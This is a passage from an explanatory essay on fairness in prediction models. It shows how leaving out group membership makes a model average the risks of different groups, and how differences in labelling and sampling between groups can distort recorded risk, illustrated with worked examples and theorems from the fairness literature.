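# How labelling and sampling differences between groups can make a group-blind model harmful

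## What a group-blind model is and what it averages over

A group-blind model is a statistical or machine-learning model that predicts something about a person without using their race, sex or other sensitive attribute as an input. Doctors use such models to estimate the risk of disease, lenders the chance of default, and judges the chance that a defendant will reoffend. Leaving the attribute out is appealing because it looks like equal treatment, and in some settings the law comes close to requiring it. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call this principle "anti-classification" and argue that it can hurt the groups it is meant to protect.

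A group-blind model cannot tell groups apart, so when the same features go with different risks in different groups, it learns an average of those risks. That average can be wrong for some or all of the groups. The risks may really differ, or they may only appear to differ because the outcome was recorded differently for each group or because people were sampled unequally.

### Features, outcome and group

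X is the set of features a model may use, such as age and body mass index. Y is the outcome, which is 1 if the person has, say, diabetes and 0 if not, and A is the person's group. Lower-case x and a are particular values of X and A. Each group has a conditional risk, P(Y=1 | X=x, A=a), which is the probability of the outcome for members of group a with features x. Each group also has a feature distribution, P(X | A=a), which describes how the features are spread within the group. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2021) call these the "labeling function" and the "unlabeled distribution" in *To Split or Not to Split*.

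Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, shows how the kinds of model differ:

- A group-blind model computes logistic(w·x), with one set of weights w for everybody.
- A group-aware model takes A as an input. In the simplest version it computes logistic(w·x + w₀a), which raises or lowers the risk of a whole group but makes age count equally in both.
- Split models compute logistic(wₐ·x), with separate weights for each group, so age can count for more in one group than in the other. Each model has only its own group's data to learn from.

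A model is group-blind if it does not receive the group attribute when it predicts. Wang and colleagues use the attribute to train their classifiers and still count them as group-blind, because the finished model never takes it as an input.

### The averaging identity

Suppose we have unlimited data and the model can take any form. Under the usual ways of scoring probability forecasts, such as squared error, the best group-blind prediction at x is then the average outcome among everyone with features x, E[Y | X=x]. Since Y is 0 or 1, this average equals P(Y=1 | X=x).

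Everyone at x belongs to exactly one group, so this probability is a sum over groups:

P(Y=1 | X=x) = Σₐ P(Y=1, A=a | X=x)

Each term is the chance that a person at x belongs to group a, times the risk for members of group a at x. That gives the identity on which much of the subject rests:

**E[Y | X=x] = Σₐ P(A=a | X=x) · E[Y | X=x, A=a]**

The best group-blind prediction is an average of the groups' own risks, weighted by how common each group is among people with the same features. A group that makes up 5% of a country may make up 60% of the people with some combination of postcode, age and income, and its risk then gets 60% of the weight in the prediction for those people. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, use this weighted average to show that when the features nearly identify a person's group, that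 group's weight approaches 1 and the blind model can recover each group's own risk.

The formula can also be used to build a group-blind model from one that uses group. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* to get race-unaware versions of established medical risk calculators. For lung cancer, they ran the calculator four times per person, as if the person were White, Black, Hispanic or Asian, and kept everything else fixed. They then averaged the four risk estimates, weighting each by that group's share of people with the same other risk factors.

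### A worked example

Take 1,000 people with identical features. Group 1 supplies 800 of them and has a risk of 10%, so 80 will fall ill. Group 2 supplies 200 and has a risk of 20%, so 40 will fall ill. That makes 120 cases in 1,000 people, and the best blind prediction is 12% for everyone:

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12%

Now suppose doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk exceeds 15%. The group-blind model predicts 12% for everyone, so doctors treat nobody. That is the right decision for group 1, whose true risk is 10%. But group 2's true risk is above 15%, so a group-aware model would have recommended treating its members, including the 40 who fall ill.

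The prediction is 2 points too high for group 1 and 8 points too low for group 2. With two groups, each group's error is the gap between the two risks (here 10 points) multiplied by the *other* group's share of the people at x, so the smaller group has the larger error. If group 2 made up more than half of the people at x, the blind prediction would exceed 15% and everyone there would get treatment. The mistake would then be treating members of group 1 who did not need it.

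More data will not fix this, because the 12% figure is already exactly right for the 1,000 people taken together. The figure is calibrated, meaning that among people given a predicted risk of r, a share r have the outcome. But a model can be calibrated over the whole population without being calibrated within each group, so anyone who checks only the pooled data will find nothing wrong.

*Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern in a model that predicts diabetes from age and body mass index, built with data on about 18,000 adults in a US national health survey. Among people with a predicted risk of 1%, about 1% had diabetes, but among Asian patients with that same prediction, about 2% did. White patients with a predicted risk of 2% had diabetes at a rate just under 1.5%. Since the screening threshold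 is about 1.5%, the model would miss some Asian patients who should be screened and send some White patients for tests they do not need. The miscalibration persisted when the researchers added family history, waist circumference, income, insurance status and several other features.

Overall accuracy can hide the problem too. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a financial-technology lender, compared a reconstructed risk model that was blind to race and gender with one that used both attributes. The two performed almost identically on AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks people by risk (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect), with the blind model scoring 0.665 and the other 0.667. Yet the blind model tended to underestimate default risk among Black borrowers.

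### The ways groups can differ

Whether group-blindness does any harm depends on how the groups differ. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) distinguish four simple cases in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. The examples here are invented.

| Type | Same in both groups | Different | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Risk given the features, P(Y given X) | Spread of features, P(X) | One town has more old people than another, but at any given age the risk of a broken hip is the same in both. |
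| Outcome shift | Spread of features, P(X) | Risk given the features, P(Y given X) | Two firms' drivers have the same ages and experience, but one firm's drivers work at night, which the data omit, and they crash more. |
| Label shift | Features given the outcome, P(X given Y) | How common the outcome is, P(Y) | Flu is going round one school and not the other; a child with flu has the same symptoms in either. |
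| Presentation shift | How common the outcome is, P(Y) | Features given the outcome, P(X given Y) | A rash is equally common on pale and dark skin but looks different in a photograph. |

Covariate shift is the harmless case, at least for the best possible model, because the groups have the same risk at any given x. Averaging their risks therefore gives that same value, and knowing the group would not improve the prediction.

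In the other three cases the conditional risk generally differs. This is least obvious for label shift, where the illness looks identical in both groups. Suppose 80% of children with flu have a fever, and so do 10% of children without it. In a school where 10% of the children have flu, a feverish child has flu with probability 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or about 47%. In a school where 1% have it, the same sum gives about 7%. The fever is the same and the risk is not. (Label shift, despite its name, has nothing to do with errors in the labels. That problem is label bias.)

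Real cases usually combine more than one kind of difference between groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that women typically go on to commit fewer violent crimes than men with similar criminal histories, so a gender-neutral score can overestimate women's risk. This is a difference in conditional risk, as in outcome shift, but men and women also differ in their criminal histories, so the distribution of features differs too. Separate tests are needed to determine which combination of differences a dataset contains.

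### Each group as a domain

The term "shift" comes from work on models that people train in one setting, or domain, and use in another, such as a scanner model built at one hospital and installed at a second. It also applies to a model whose users resemble its training data in every respect, if we treat each *group* as a domain. A single model then has to serve two domains at once, and if their conditional risks differ, what it learns from one leads to errors in the other. Pfohl and colleagues assume for most of their analysis that the training and deployment populations match, and the differences between groups remain even with arbitrarily large and representative datasets.

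The older kind of shift, between the data and the world, can occur alongside the shift between groups. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, recast fairness problems as a move from a biased training set to a deployment population without that bias, which may be hypothetical. A shift between groups can exist even when the data has no flaws.

### Where a difference in conditional risk comes from

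Wang and colleagues list three reasons why the data may differ between groups: inherent differences, differences in labelling and differences in sampling. These reasons call for different responses, and the data alone may not reveal which one applies. The worked example shows why, with the observed figures still at 10% for group 1 and 20% for group 2, and the threshold at 15%.

If the difference is real, group 2 has twice the risk, perhaps because of something the features leave out, such as worse access to care. It is then correct to treat group 2 and not group 1, and the blind model fails group 2.

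The difference in recorded risk may instead come from labelling. The data contain a recorded label, Y′, in place of the true outcome, Y. Suppose the true risk at x is 20% in both groups, but doctors miss half of the cases in group 1. The records then show 10% for group 1 and 20% for group 2, as before. Everyone should now be treated, but the blind model treats nobody and a group-aware model treats only group 2. Corbett-Davies and Goel give a real example from criminal justice. Police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same offence, particularly minor drug use, so a model that predicts arrests can overstate minorities' risk of reoffending.

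The difference in recorded risk may also come from sampling. Suppose the true risk is 10% in both groups, but the data for group 2 include every sick person and only four in nine healthy people. For every 100 people in group 2, the records then contain 10 sick and 40 healthy people, so the recorded risk is 20%. Nobody needs treatment at the true risk of 10%. The group-aware model therefore makes worse decisions than the group-blind one, because it treats group 2 unnecessarily.

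So three different underlying situations could have produced the same table of numbers. Jones and Glocker make the general point that, for any training dataset, one can construct opposing causal accounts that fit it equally well, and that a model appropriate under one is inappropriate under another.

Sampling can also cause harm without changing either group's recorded risk. If group 2's true risk is 20% but under-recruitment cuts its share of the data at x from 20% to 5%, the average gives group 2 less weight and the blind prediction falls from 12% to 10.5%. A group-aware model with enough data would be unaffected.

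### Two meanings of harm

"Harmful" has two senses in this literature, and they come apart more often than one might expect.

In the first sense, a model harms a group if it is less accurate for that group than another available model would have been. Wang and colleagues use the word this way, and their theorem on the benefit of splitting measures the loss. Pfohl and colleagues show that even the best possible model will usually perform better on some groups than on others, so unequal accuracy between groups alone does not establish this kind of harm.

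In the second sense, a model harms a group if it leads to worse decisions for its members. Manski (2021) links the two senses in *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment*. If clinicians know the risks accurately and choose what is best for each patient, dropping a predictive feature can never improve care, and makes it worse only where the best treatment would have changed. In the worked example, group 1 is harmed in the first sense (12% instead of 10%) but not in the second. Manski concludes that race-free assessment "would harm patients of all races", but the assumption about clinicians matters a good deal in practice.

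In the diabetes study, 84% of Asian patients and 97% of Black patients would get the same screening recommendation with or without race in the model. Including race was worth 0.077 per Asian patient and 0.015 per person overall, where 1 is the cost of a single screening. These gains are small, even though the predictions were off by a factor of two, because the threshold is set where the benefits and costs of screening balance. The patients whose recommendation changes are therefore mostly those for whom it makes little difference. The 2025 study of heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer found that decisions were unchanged for at least 95% of people, though it assumed the race-aware calculators were accurate. If statins were rationed to the quarter of patients at highest risk of heart disease, the gain to Black patients from a race-aware model would be about 80 per 10,000 people, counting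 the benefit of treating one true case as 1. Without rationing, no group gained more than 17 per 10,000 for any of the three diseases.

A change in predictions can also alter many decisions without detectably changing outcomes. Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, compared two versions of a calculator for urinary infections in small children, one with race and one without. The recommendation on taking a urine sample by catheter changed for 34 of 112 Black children, mostly from no to yes, and the share of infections caught became more similar between Black and other children. The expected value of the outcomes barely changed (0.9504 against 0.9499). I would not rely on this too heavily, because the sample is small and the version without race also gained two new predictors.

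The direction of an error matters as well as its size. *Predictably unequal*, an article on clinical prediction and health disparities, separates "polar" predictions, where everyone prefers the same end of the scale (bail, a loan, a donor organ), from "non-polar" ones, where a patient wants an accurate answer, such as when deciding whether to take a statin. In a non-polar setting, an error in either direction can lead to a worse choice. In a polar setting, an error can help or hurt the person, depending on its direction. A gender-neutral score that overestimates a woman's risk of reoffending can bring her a harsher decision. The blind scores in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* underestimated Black borrowers' risk of default, which makes a loan easier to get, though a borrower who then cannot repay it may be no better off.

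## When one model cannot be accurate for two groups

In the worked example, the best blind prediction was 12%, which was 2 points too high for group 1 and 8 points too low for group 2. A developer who worried about group 2 could raise the prediction, but that would make it less accurate for group 1. Wang and colleagues studied the blind model that does as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst, and asked how much better a pair of split models would do.

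### The benefit of splitting

Let r₁(x) and r₂(x) be the conditional risks of the two groups at features x, and let h(x) be a model's prediction. The model's loss on group a is the average distance between its predictions and that group's risks:

Lₐ(h) = average of |h(X) − rₐ(X)| over members of group a

This is absolute loss, which compares the prediction with the person's risk and not with what later happens to them. If someone's risk is 10% and the model predicts 10%, the loss is zero even if that person falls ill.

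Wang and colleagues define the benefit-of-splitting as the difference between two worst-group losses:

**benefit-of-splitting = min over h of max{L₁(h), L₂(h)} − max{min over h of L₁(h), min over h of L₂(h)}**

The first term is the lowest score any blind model can get, where a model's score is the worse of its losses on the two groups. The second term is the worse of the two groups' losses when each group has its own best model.

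If the distributions are known, the benefit of splitting is never negative, because both groups could still use the best blind model. The best model for each group must therefore do at least as well on that group as the blind model does.

If the models can take any form, the best split pair simply predicts r₁ for group 1 and r₂ for group 2, with zero loss. The benefit-of-splitting then equals the worst-group loss of the best blind model. That loss is hard to calculate directly, because it involves a search over every possible function. Theorem 1 in the paper bounds it using two quantities: how far apart the groups' risks are, and how much their features overlap. For absolute loss, with the gap in risk written as g(x) = |r₁(x) − r₂(x)|, the benefit is at most the smaller of

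- ½ × (mean of g), taking whichever group has the larger mean
- √(mean of g²) × √(1 − TV), taking whichever group has the smaller mean

and at least

- ½ × [(mean of g) − √(mean of g²) × d₂], taking whichever group gives the larger value.

TV is the total variation distance between the two feature distributions. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when the groups share no feature values. Marton's divergence, d₂, also runs from 0 to 1 between these two cases, but its value can depend on which group comes first.

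Each upper bound comes from a different blind model. One predicts the midpoint between the two groups' risks at every x, so it is wrong by half the gap for both groups. The other predicts the weighted average from the averaging identity, treating the two groups as equal in size. Its predictions are close to each group's risk wherever that group is more common, so it is accurate for both groups when they seldom share features.

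### Three extreme cases

Suppose first that the groups have the same conditional risk at every x, as under covariate shift. Then the gap is zero everywhere, so both bounds are zero, however much the groups' feature distributions differ.

Suppose the groups have the same feature distribution but different risks. Then TV and d₂ are both zero, and the upper and lower bounds meet at half the mean gap. If the risks are 10% and 20% at every x, a blind model minimizes the larger of the two groups' errors by predicting 15%, which is wrong by 5 points for each group. Any prediction's distances from 10% and 20% add up to at least 10 points, so the error for at least one group must be 5 points or more, even with more data or a more sophisticated blind model.

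The compromise has its own drawbacks. In the worked example, moving from 12% to 15% cuts group 2's error from 8 points to 5 but raises group 1's from 2 to 5. Since group 1 is four times as large, the average error per person rises from 3.2 points to 5. The prediction also stops being calibrated for the population as a whole, because only 120 of the 1,000 people given a risk of 15% will fall ill. The change would not affect anyone's treatment either, since the doctors treat only patients whose predicted risk is above 15%.

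At the last extreme, the groups do not overlap at all. Suppose everyone in group 1 is under 40, everyone in group 2 is over 60, and their risks are again 10% and 20%. A model that uses only age can predict 10% for the younger people and 20% for the older ones, which matches the risk in each group. TV is 1, the upper bound is zero, and splitting adds nothing. The model is still group-blind by definition, but age gives it all the information that group membership would.

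A blind model therefore does most harm, by this measure, when the groups look alike but have different risks. If the groups look different, a flexible enough model can treat them differently without being told who belongs to which.

### Partial overlap

Most real groups fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose the only feature is whether a patient is young or old. Most of group 1 is young, and the same proportion of group 2 is old. At either age, the risk is 10% in group 1 and 20% in group 2. The table applies Theorem 1 and the exact formula that Wang and colleagues derive for absolute loss to this invented case. The last three columns are in percentage points.

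| Share of each group at its typical age | TV | Lower bound | Exact benefit | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 2.6 | 3 | 5 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bounds are exact at both ends. In between, the upper bound can be several times too high, so a large upper bound is weak evidence that splitting would help.

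The average benefit of 1 point in the 90% row also hides larger errors for some people. The blind model behind this figure predicts 10% for the young and 20% for the old, which is exactly right for nine-tenths of each group and wrong by 10 points for the rest. An old member of group 1 gets the risk of group 2, and a young member of group 2 gets the risk of group 1. The whole error falls on people whose age is typical of the other group. Using squared loss spreads the error only a little. With groups of equal size, the best predictions become 11% and 19%, and those for old members of group 1 are still off by 9 points.

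### Limits of the data and limits of the model

So far the blind model could be any function. In practice, a developer picks a family of models, such as logistic regressions or decision trees of a certain depth, and looks for the best model in that family. A simple family may contain no blind model that is accurate for both groups, even though a more flexible blind model would be.

Theorem 3 in the paper covers this situation. Wang and colleagues restrict both the blind model and the split models to the same family and find the best model in it for each group. The benefit is then at most the average disagreement between those two models, measured on whichever group gives the smaller figure. It is at least

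½ × (largest average disagreement) − TV − 1.5 × (sum of the two best models' losses).

If the two groups' best models nearly agree, training a separate model for each group can help only a little, since either model would work for everybody. If the best models disagree strongly and the groups' features are similar, splitting must help. But the upper bound does not depend on how much the features overlap, so when both the best models and the features differ, the theorem does not determine how large the benefit is. The lower bound also cannot guarantee any benefit once the total variation distance between the groups' feature distributions reaches ½, because two models that predict between 0 and 1 cannot disagree by more than 1.

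Wang and colleagues show why the theorem cannot settle this case, using an example with a single numeric feature, x. In both groups, x follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Group 1 is centred at −μ, and everyone above −μ is positive. Group 2 is centred at +μ, and everyone *below* +μ is positive. Half of each group is therefore positive.

Each rule in a family of threshold rules marks people as positive either if they are above some cut-off or if they are below it. A rule of the form "positive if above a" is perfect for group 1, and one of the form "positive if below b" is perfect for group 2. But any rule of the first form misclassifies at least half of group 2. If the cut-off is at or below the group's centre, the rule wrongly marks the whole upper half as positive. If the cut-off is higher, it wrongly marks the whole lower half as negative. Rules of the second form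 fail group 1 in the same way. Every blind threshold rule therefore has a loss of at least ½ on one of the groups, which is no better than a coin toss. The split rules have a loss of zero, so the benefit-of-splitting is ½.

Suppose the model can now use interval rules, which mark people as positive if they fall between two cut-offs. The interval from −μ to +μ contains the upper half of group 1 and the lower half of group 2, and misclassifies only the few people who lie beyond the other group's centre. With μ = 1, which puts the centres two standard deviations apart, it misclassifies about 2.3% of each group. With μ = 2, it misclassifies about 3 people in 100,000. The benefit-of-splitting is now almost zero, although the data are the same and the model still does not take group as an input.

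The interval rule cannot help when μ = 0, because both groups then have the same distribution of x, and at every x one group is positive and the other negative. Given such data, any blind model, however flexible, has a loss of at least ½ on one group. When μ is large, the limit comes from the choice of model, and a richer model could remove it without using the sensitive attribute. A developer who sees a poor result for one group should therefore find out whether the data or the model is responsible.

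Wang and colleagues conjecture that when both risks and features differ between groups, splitting generally helps less with richer model families. They prove a version of this for neural networks with one hidden layer, under technical conditions on the function to be learned. The benefit of splitting is at most the overlap bound from Theorem 1 plus a term proportional to 1/√k, where k is the number of hidden units. Using four times as many units would halve the extra term but not change the overlap bound, which depends on the data.

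A blind model can also be made more flexible by letting it sort people into its own groups. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) describes an algorithm that learns such a grouping from the features and fits a classifier to each part, and includes a proof that this can perform at least as well as dividing the data by the sensitive attribute. This is consistent with Theorem 1 because the proof measures the new classifiers' performance on the groups that the algorithm found, which need not match the demographic ones. The algorithm assigns people to groups using only their features, so the combined model is still group-blind. If two demographic groups have identical features and risks of 10% and 20%, the algorithm cannot tell them apart either.

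### When a group-aware model still fails

Giving a model group membership as an input does not always remove the conflict. *Decoupled Classifiers for Group-Fair and Efficient Machine Learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which one feature, x₁, predicts the outcome perfectly in both groups but in opposite directions. A positive x₁ means that a person has the outcome in the majority group but not in the minority group, and a negative x₁ means the reverse.

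The most accurate blind linear classifier fits the majority, so it is right about everyone in the majority and wrong about everyone in the minority. Even with the group as an input, no linear classifier can be more than 50% accurate on both groups at once. A linear classifier adds up weighted inputs and checks whether the total is above zero, and it has only one weight for x₁. The group input can move the cut-off for one group relative to the other, but it cannot reverse the direction of x₁'s effect.

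Suppose two groups are the same size and half of each is positive. The group-aware classifier does best by classifying one group perfectly and giving everyone in the other the same answer. It is wrong about half of the second group, or a quarter of all people. A blind classifier would be wrong about half of all people, while split classifiers would make no errors.

Dwork and colleagues call a model "coupled" if it has to share parameters between groups like this. Their *cost of coupling* is the loss of the best coupled model minus the loss of the best split models, for the distribution of people that makes this difference largest. They prove that it is at least ¼ for linear regression, linear classifiers and decision trees of limited size. They also show that if the cost is c, then in some population every model in the family gives at least one group a loss at least c higher than that group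 would get from another model in the family. A developer who picks one model for everybody in that population has to decide which group gets the higher loss.

Wang and colleagues' benefit-of-splitting compares split models with a blind model for a given population, whereas Dwork and colleagues' cost of coupling compares split models with a group-aware model for the worst possible population. Wang and colleagues also consider the worst case, proving that for linear classifiers and for decision trees, some population has a benefit-of-splitting of at least ½. In their proof, everyone has the same x, but the correct answer for group 1 is the opposite of the correct answer for group 2. A simple group-aware model would solve this problem by shifting the cut-off, but it would not solve the one with opposite directions.

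The accuracy lost through coupling depends on the family of models, as the threshold example suggests. A decision tree of unlimited size loses none, because it can split on group first and then grow a separate tree for each group. Fitting a separate linear model to each group is equivalent to adding an interaction term between group and every other feature to a single model. A risk calculator that only adds a fixed number of points for race or sex lacks those terms, so it is still coupled even though it is group-aware.

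Dwork and colleagues trained linear classifiers to recognise people in suits, using 462 pictures of men in suits, 44 of women in suits and 1,295 pictures without suits. They then compared the ten pictures of women that the coupled and split classifiers each ranked most likely to show a suit. Eight pictures were in both top tens. One of the other two in the coupled classifier's top ten showed a woman in a tuxedo, which may mean that the classifier had learned to detect the kind of suits men wear. Adding gender as an input did not change its top ten. Both methods were 94.5% accurate overall, and Dwork and colleagues present the case only as an anecdote.

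### The experiment on 40 datasets

Wang and colleagues tested Theorem 3 on 40 datasets from OpenML, a public repository. They used between 8,000 and 10,000 records per group, so a shortage of data should not have affected the results much. For each dataset they trained a blind model and a pair of split models, first with logistic regression and then with decision trees of depth 7. When training the blind model, they adjusted each group's weight to reduce the larger of the two groups' losses.

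They also estimated the two quantities in the theorem. They measured disagreement by running both split models on every record and comparing the answers. They estimated TV by training a small neural network to predict the group from the other features, since groups that are easy to tell apart must have different feature distributions.

The results fit the theorem. Splitting brought little benefit wherever the two groups' best models nearly agreed. It brought a large benefit on datasets 122 and 1169, where the best models disagreed strongly but the groups' features were similar. Where both the best models and the features differed, splitting brought a noticeable benefit on every dataset with logistic regression, but only a small one on some datasets with trees, including dataset 1240. We would expect this if a tree can pick up group differences from the features where a logistic regression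 cannot, though comparing two model families is limited evidence for the general conjecture.

The main weakness is the choice of groups. Wang and colleagues made every categorical feature binary by separating its most common value from all the others, then used the first binary feature as the "sensitive attribute". This feature was not necessarily race, sex or anything similar, and in the two datasets with a guaranteed benefit it was not an attribute of people.

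Dataset 1169 is *airlines*, by Bifet and Ikonomovska (2014), where the task is to predict whether a flight will be delayed. Only the outcome column originally has two values, so the groups must have come from splitting a category, such as the carrier or the airport, into its most common value and all the others. Dataset 122 is *BNG(colic,nominal,1000000)*, by Pfahringer, Holmes and colleagues (2014). It contains a million artificial records based on OpenML's *colic*, a database of surgeries on horses. The task is to predict whether a horse's lesion was surgical, and the first two-valued feature that OpenML lists is whether the horse had surgery. The groups were therefore probably horses that had surgery and horses that did not, which would explain why the same symptoms went with different answers in each.

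The experiment still tests the theorem despite these choices, because the theorem holds for any two groups. But the results don't show how often race or sex creates a large benefit in medicine or lending, or how large it would be. Dwork and colleagues had used the same shortcut in an earlier test with linear regression on 45 OpenML datasets. Their method improved results on many datasets and worsened them on far fewer, but it could also use one group's data to train the other group's model. Without this data sharing, coupled models did significantly better than split ones on a number of datasets.

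### What the results assume

The guarantee that splitting never hurts assumes that the distributions are known. With limited data, a split model for a small group may fit the noise in its few records and do worse than the blind model.

Even measuring the benefit is difficult without that knowledge. Wang and colleagues showed this with two artificial groups of 10,000 for which they could calculate the true answer. Here they scored models by false error rate, which is the larger of the share of healthy people wrongly flagged and the share of sick people missed. Training a blind model and a split pair and comparing them gave poor estimates with all three types of model they tried. They got closer by estimating each group's risk and the chance of belonging to each group, then calculating the benefit from those estimates. With the true values of these quantities, the calculation gave the right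 answer.

Using worst-group loss is also a choice, and it can make blindness look less harmful than it is. Developers usually train a model to minimise average loss, which in the worked example leaves group 2 with an error of 8 points. The benefit-of-splitting is only 5 points, because it compares the split models with a blind model trained to minimise worst-group loss, however small the worse-off group is.

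Worst-group loss can show no benefit from splitting even when a blind model's predictions for one group are clearly wrong. This happens with cross-entropy, a common training loss that penalises a model according to how little probability it gave to what actually happened. Even perfect risk estimates have a positive cross-entropy, since nobody can know who will fall ill, and the loss is higher for a group with a risk of 20% than for one with a risk of 10%. With natural logarithms, perfect predictions have a loss of 0.325 for group 1 and 0.500 for group 2, so the worst-group loss of the split models is 0.500. If a blind model predicts 20% for everyone, group 2's loss is still 0.500, and group 1's rises only to 0.362. The worst-group loss is unchanged, so the benefit-of-splitting is zero, yet the blind model doubles the estimated risk of everyone in group 1. Wang and colleagues' lower bound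 for cross-entropy reflects this problem by subtracting half the difference between the groups' unavoidable losses. Using absolute distance from the true risk as the loss avoids the problem, but developers can rarely observe that distance.

Finally, the theorems treat the outcome in the data as the true one. In the earlier case of missed diagnoses, the records show risks of 10% and 20%, but the true risk is 20% in both groups. The formula still gives a benefit of 5 points from splitting when applied to the records. But the split models are 10 points off the true risk for group 1, while the blind compromise of 15% is 5 points off for each group.

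## Labels recorded differently for different groups

Missed diagnoses are only one source of label bias. Others distort the records in different ways.

### How the records come to differ

The records often do not contain the outcome, so developers train the model on a stand-in, called a proxy. Insurers record what a patient's care cost but not how much care they needed, and police record arrests but not offences. A proxy can cause harm when its relationship to the outcome differs between groups.

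*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) cites two studies that estimated the behaviour for which arrests or tickets are a proxy. In Seattle, researchers used surveys and ethnographic observation to estimate who was delivering drugs, and found that concentrating police in certain areas led to a higher arrest rate for Black people delivering drugs than for white people doing the same. Another team estimated speeding from mobile phone movements, and found that ticketing still varied between neighbourhoods after adjusting for how much people sped.

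Sometimes a person decides the label, as when managers rate employees or annotators mark online comments as toxic or harmless. If they hold groups to different standards, the same behaviour gets different labels.

In other cases the outcome happens but nobody records it. For example, someone with diabetes who rarely sees a doctor may never get a diagnosis. In *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024) assume that uninsured people need more severe symptoms before a doctor diagnoses them, and that doctors never diagnose diabetes in someone who does not have it. Under these assumptions, the only errors in the labels are missed diagnoses. Labels from annotators or proxies can be wrong in both directions, since a patient with high medical costs, for example, is not always especially ill.

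### A causal account of proxy labels

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes these problems with a causal diagram, in which an arrow between two variables means that one affects the other. The diagram includes both the recorded label and the true outcome, which nobody observes directly. A systematic difference between the two is called outcome measurement error.

Medical spending depends partly on need, because sick people generally use more care. But it also depends on whether patients can get to a clinic and whether they trust the doctor there, and these things can differ by race. Race can therefore affect spending independently of need. When spending is the label, two patients with equal needs can get different labels, and a model that predicts the label learns that difference.

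Decisions about patients can also distort the labels. Enrolling a patient in a treatment programme may raise the cost of their care while improving their health, so the patient looks needier in the records even though their need has fallen.

The features can be distorted in the same way as the label. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues imagine two people with identical arrest records, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because offences there are more likely to lead to arrest. If the neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, this person is less likely than the other to offend again but more likely to be arrested again. The recorded difference in risk has the opposite sign from the true one, which is one reason giving a model more information can make it worse.

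### From true risk to recorded risk

For a yes-or-no outcome, the effect of such errors on the records is easy to calculate. For one group, let r(x) be the true risk at features x. The missed rate, m, is the share of actual positives recorded as negative, and the false-positive rate, f, is the share of actual negatives recorded as positive.

A recorded positive is either a true positive that the records caught, with probability (1 − m) × r(x), or a true negative that they got wrong, with probability f × (1 − r(x)). Adding these together and collecting terms gives

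**recorded risk = (1 − m − f) × r(x) + f**

Each group has its own m and f.

*How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same equation and proves that, within each group, recorded risk is a linear function of true risk, with slope 1 − m − f and intercept f (Theorem 5.1). The proof assumes that whether a label flips depends only on a person's group and true outcome, not on their other features.

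Missed cases lower every recorded risk by the same proportion, so the drop in percentage points is largest where the true risk is high. If 40% of true cases are missed and there are no false positives, a true risk of 50% is recorded as 30%, and a true risk of 5% as 3%. False positives raise low risks the most. If 10% of non-cases are recorded as cases and no true cases are missed, a true risk of 1% is recorded as 10.9%, and a true risk of 50% as 55%. As long as the two error rates add up to less than 100%, people within a group stay in the right order of risk, but the order between people in different groups can change if the groups have different error rates.

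Suppose that groups A and B each have 1,000 people with the same features and a true risk of 20%, so 200 people in each group are ill. Doctors record all 200 cases in group A but miss 40% of those in group B, which leaves 120:

- Group A: (1 − 0 − 0) × 20% + 0 = 20%
- Group B: (1 − 0.4 − 0) × 20% + 0 = 12%

The groups now have different recorded risks even though their true risks are the same. If doctors had missed 40% of cases in both groups, the recorded risk would be too low, but it would be 12% in both.

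Leaving group out of the model does not undo the error. By the averaging identity, the best group-blind prediction at these features is 16%. That is too low for everyone, including the members of group A, whose own records are complete. At other features the prediction depends on who is there. If the true risk is still 20%, the model predicts 19.2% where group A makes up 90% of people and 12.8% where group B does. With a treatment threshold of 15%, doctors would treat everyone in the mostly-A set and nobody in the mostly-B set, although the model never received anyone's group. (A group-aware model would predict 12% for everyone in group B, which is worse still.)

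If the groups have the same true risk at every x, their recorded risks must be linearly related. Favier and colleagues prove this in Theorem 6.6, which provides a partial test of whether the true risks are equal. In one of their invented datasets, the share of men with a positive label is 0 for those with a bachelor's degree, 3/4 with a master's and 1 with a doctorate. For women, the shares are 0, 1/2 and 2/3. The women's share is always two-thirds of the men's, as it would be if men and women deserved the label equally often at each level but a third of the deserving women did not get it. In another dataset, men and women have equal shares at bachelor's and doctoral level but not at master's level. No straight line fits those points, so flips that depend only on group and true outcome cannot have produced them from equal risks.

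Finding a straight line proves much less, because a real difference in risk can follow one too. Even if flips are responsible, Favier and colleagues show that more than one set of flip rates can usually explain the same data. Any of these situations would produce recorded risks of 20% in group A and 12% in group B:

| True risk in A | True risk in B | Errors in the records |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12% | None |
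| 20% | 20% | 40% of B's positives go unrecorded |
| 25% | 25% | 20% of A's positives and 52% of B's go unrecorded |
| 12% | 12% | One in eleven of A's negatives appears as a positive |

Methods for learning from noisy labels therefore have to assume the flip rates or get them from somewhere else.

The formula also fails when labelling errors depend on the features. In Mikhaeil and colleagues' diabetes model, doctors are more likely to miss mild cases than severe ones, so the share of cases missed among uninsured people varies with their other characteristics. The relationship between true and recorded risk is then no longer linear.

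### Medical spending as a label for need

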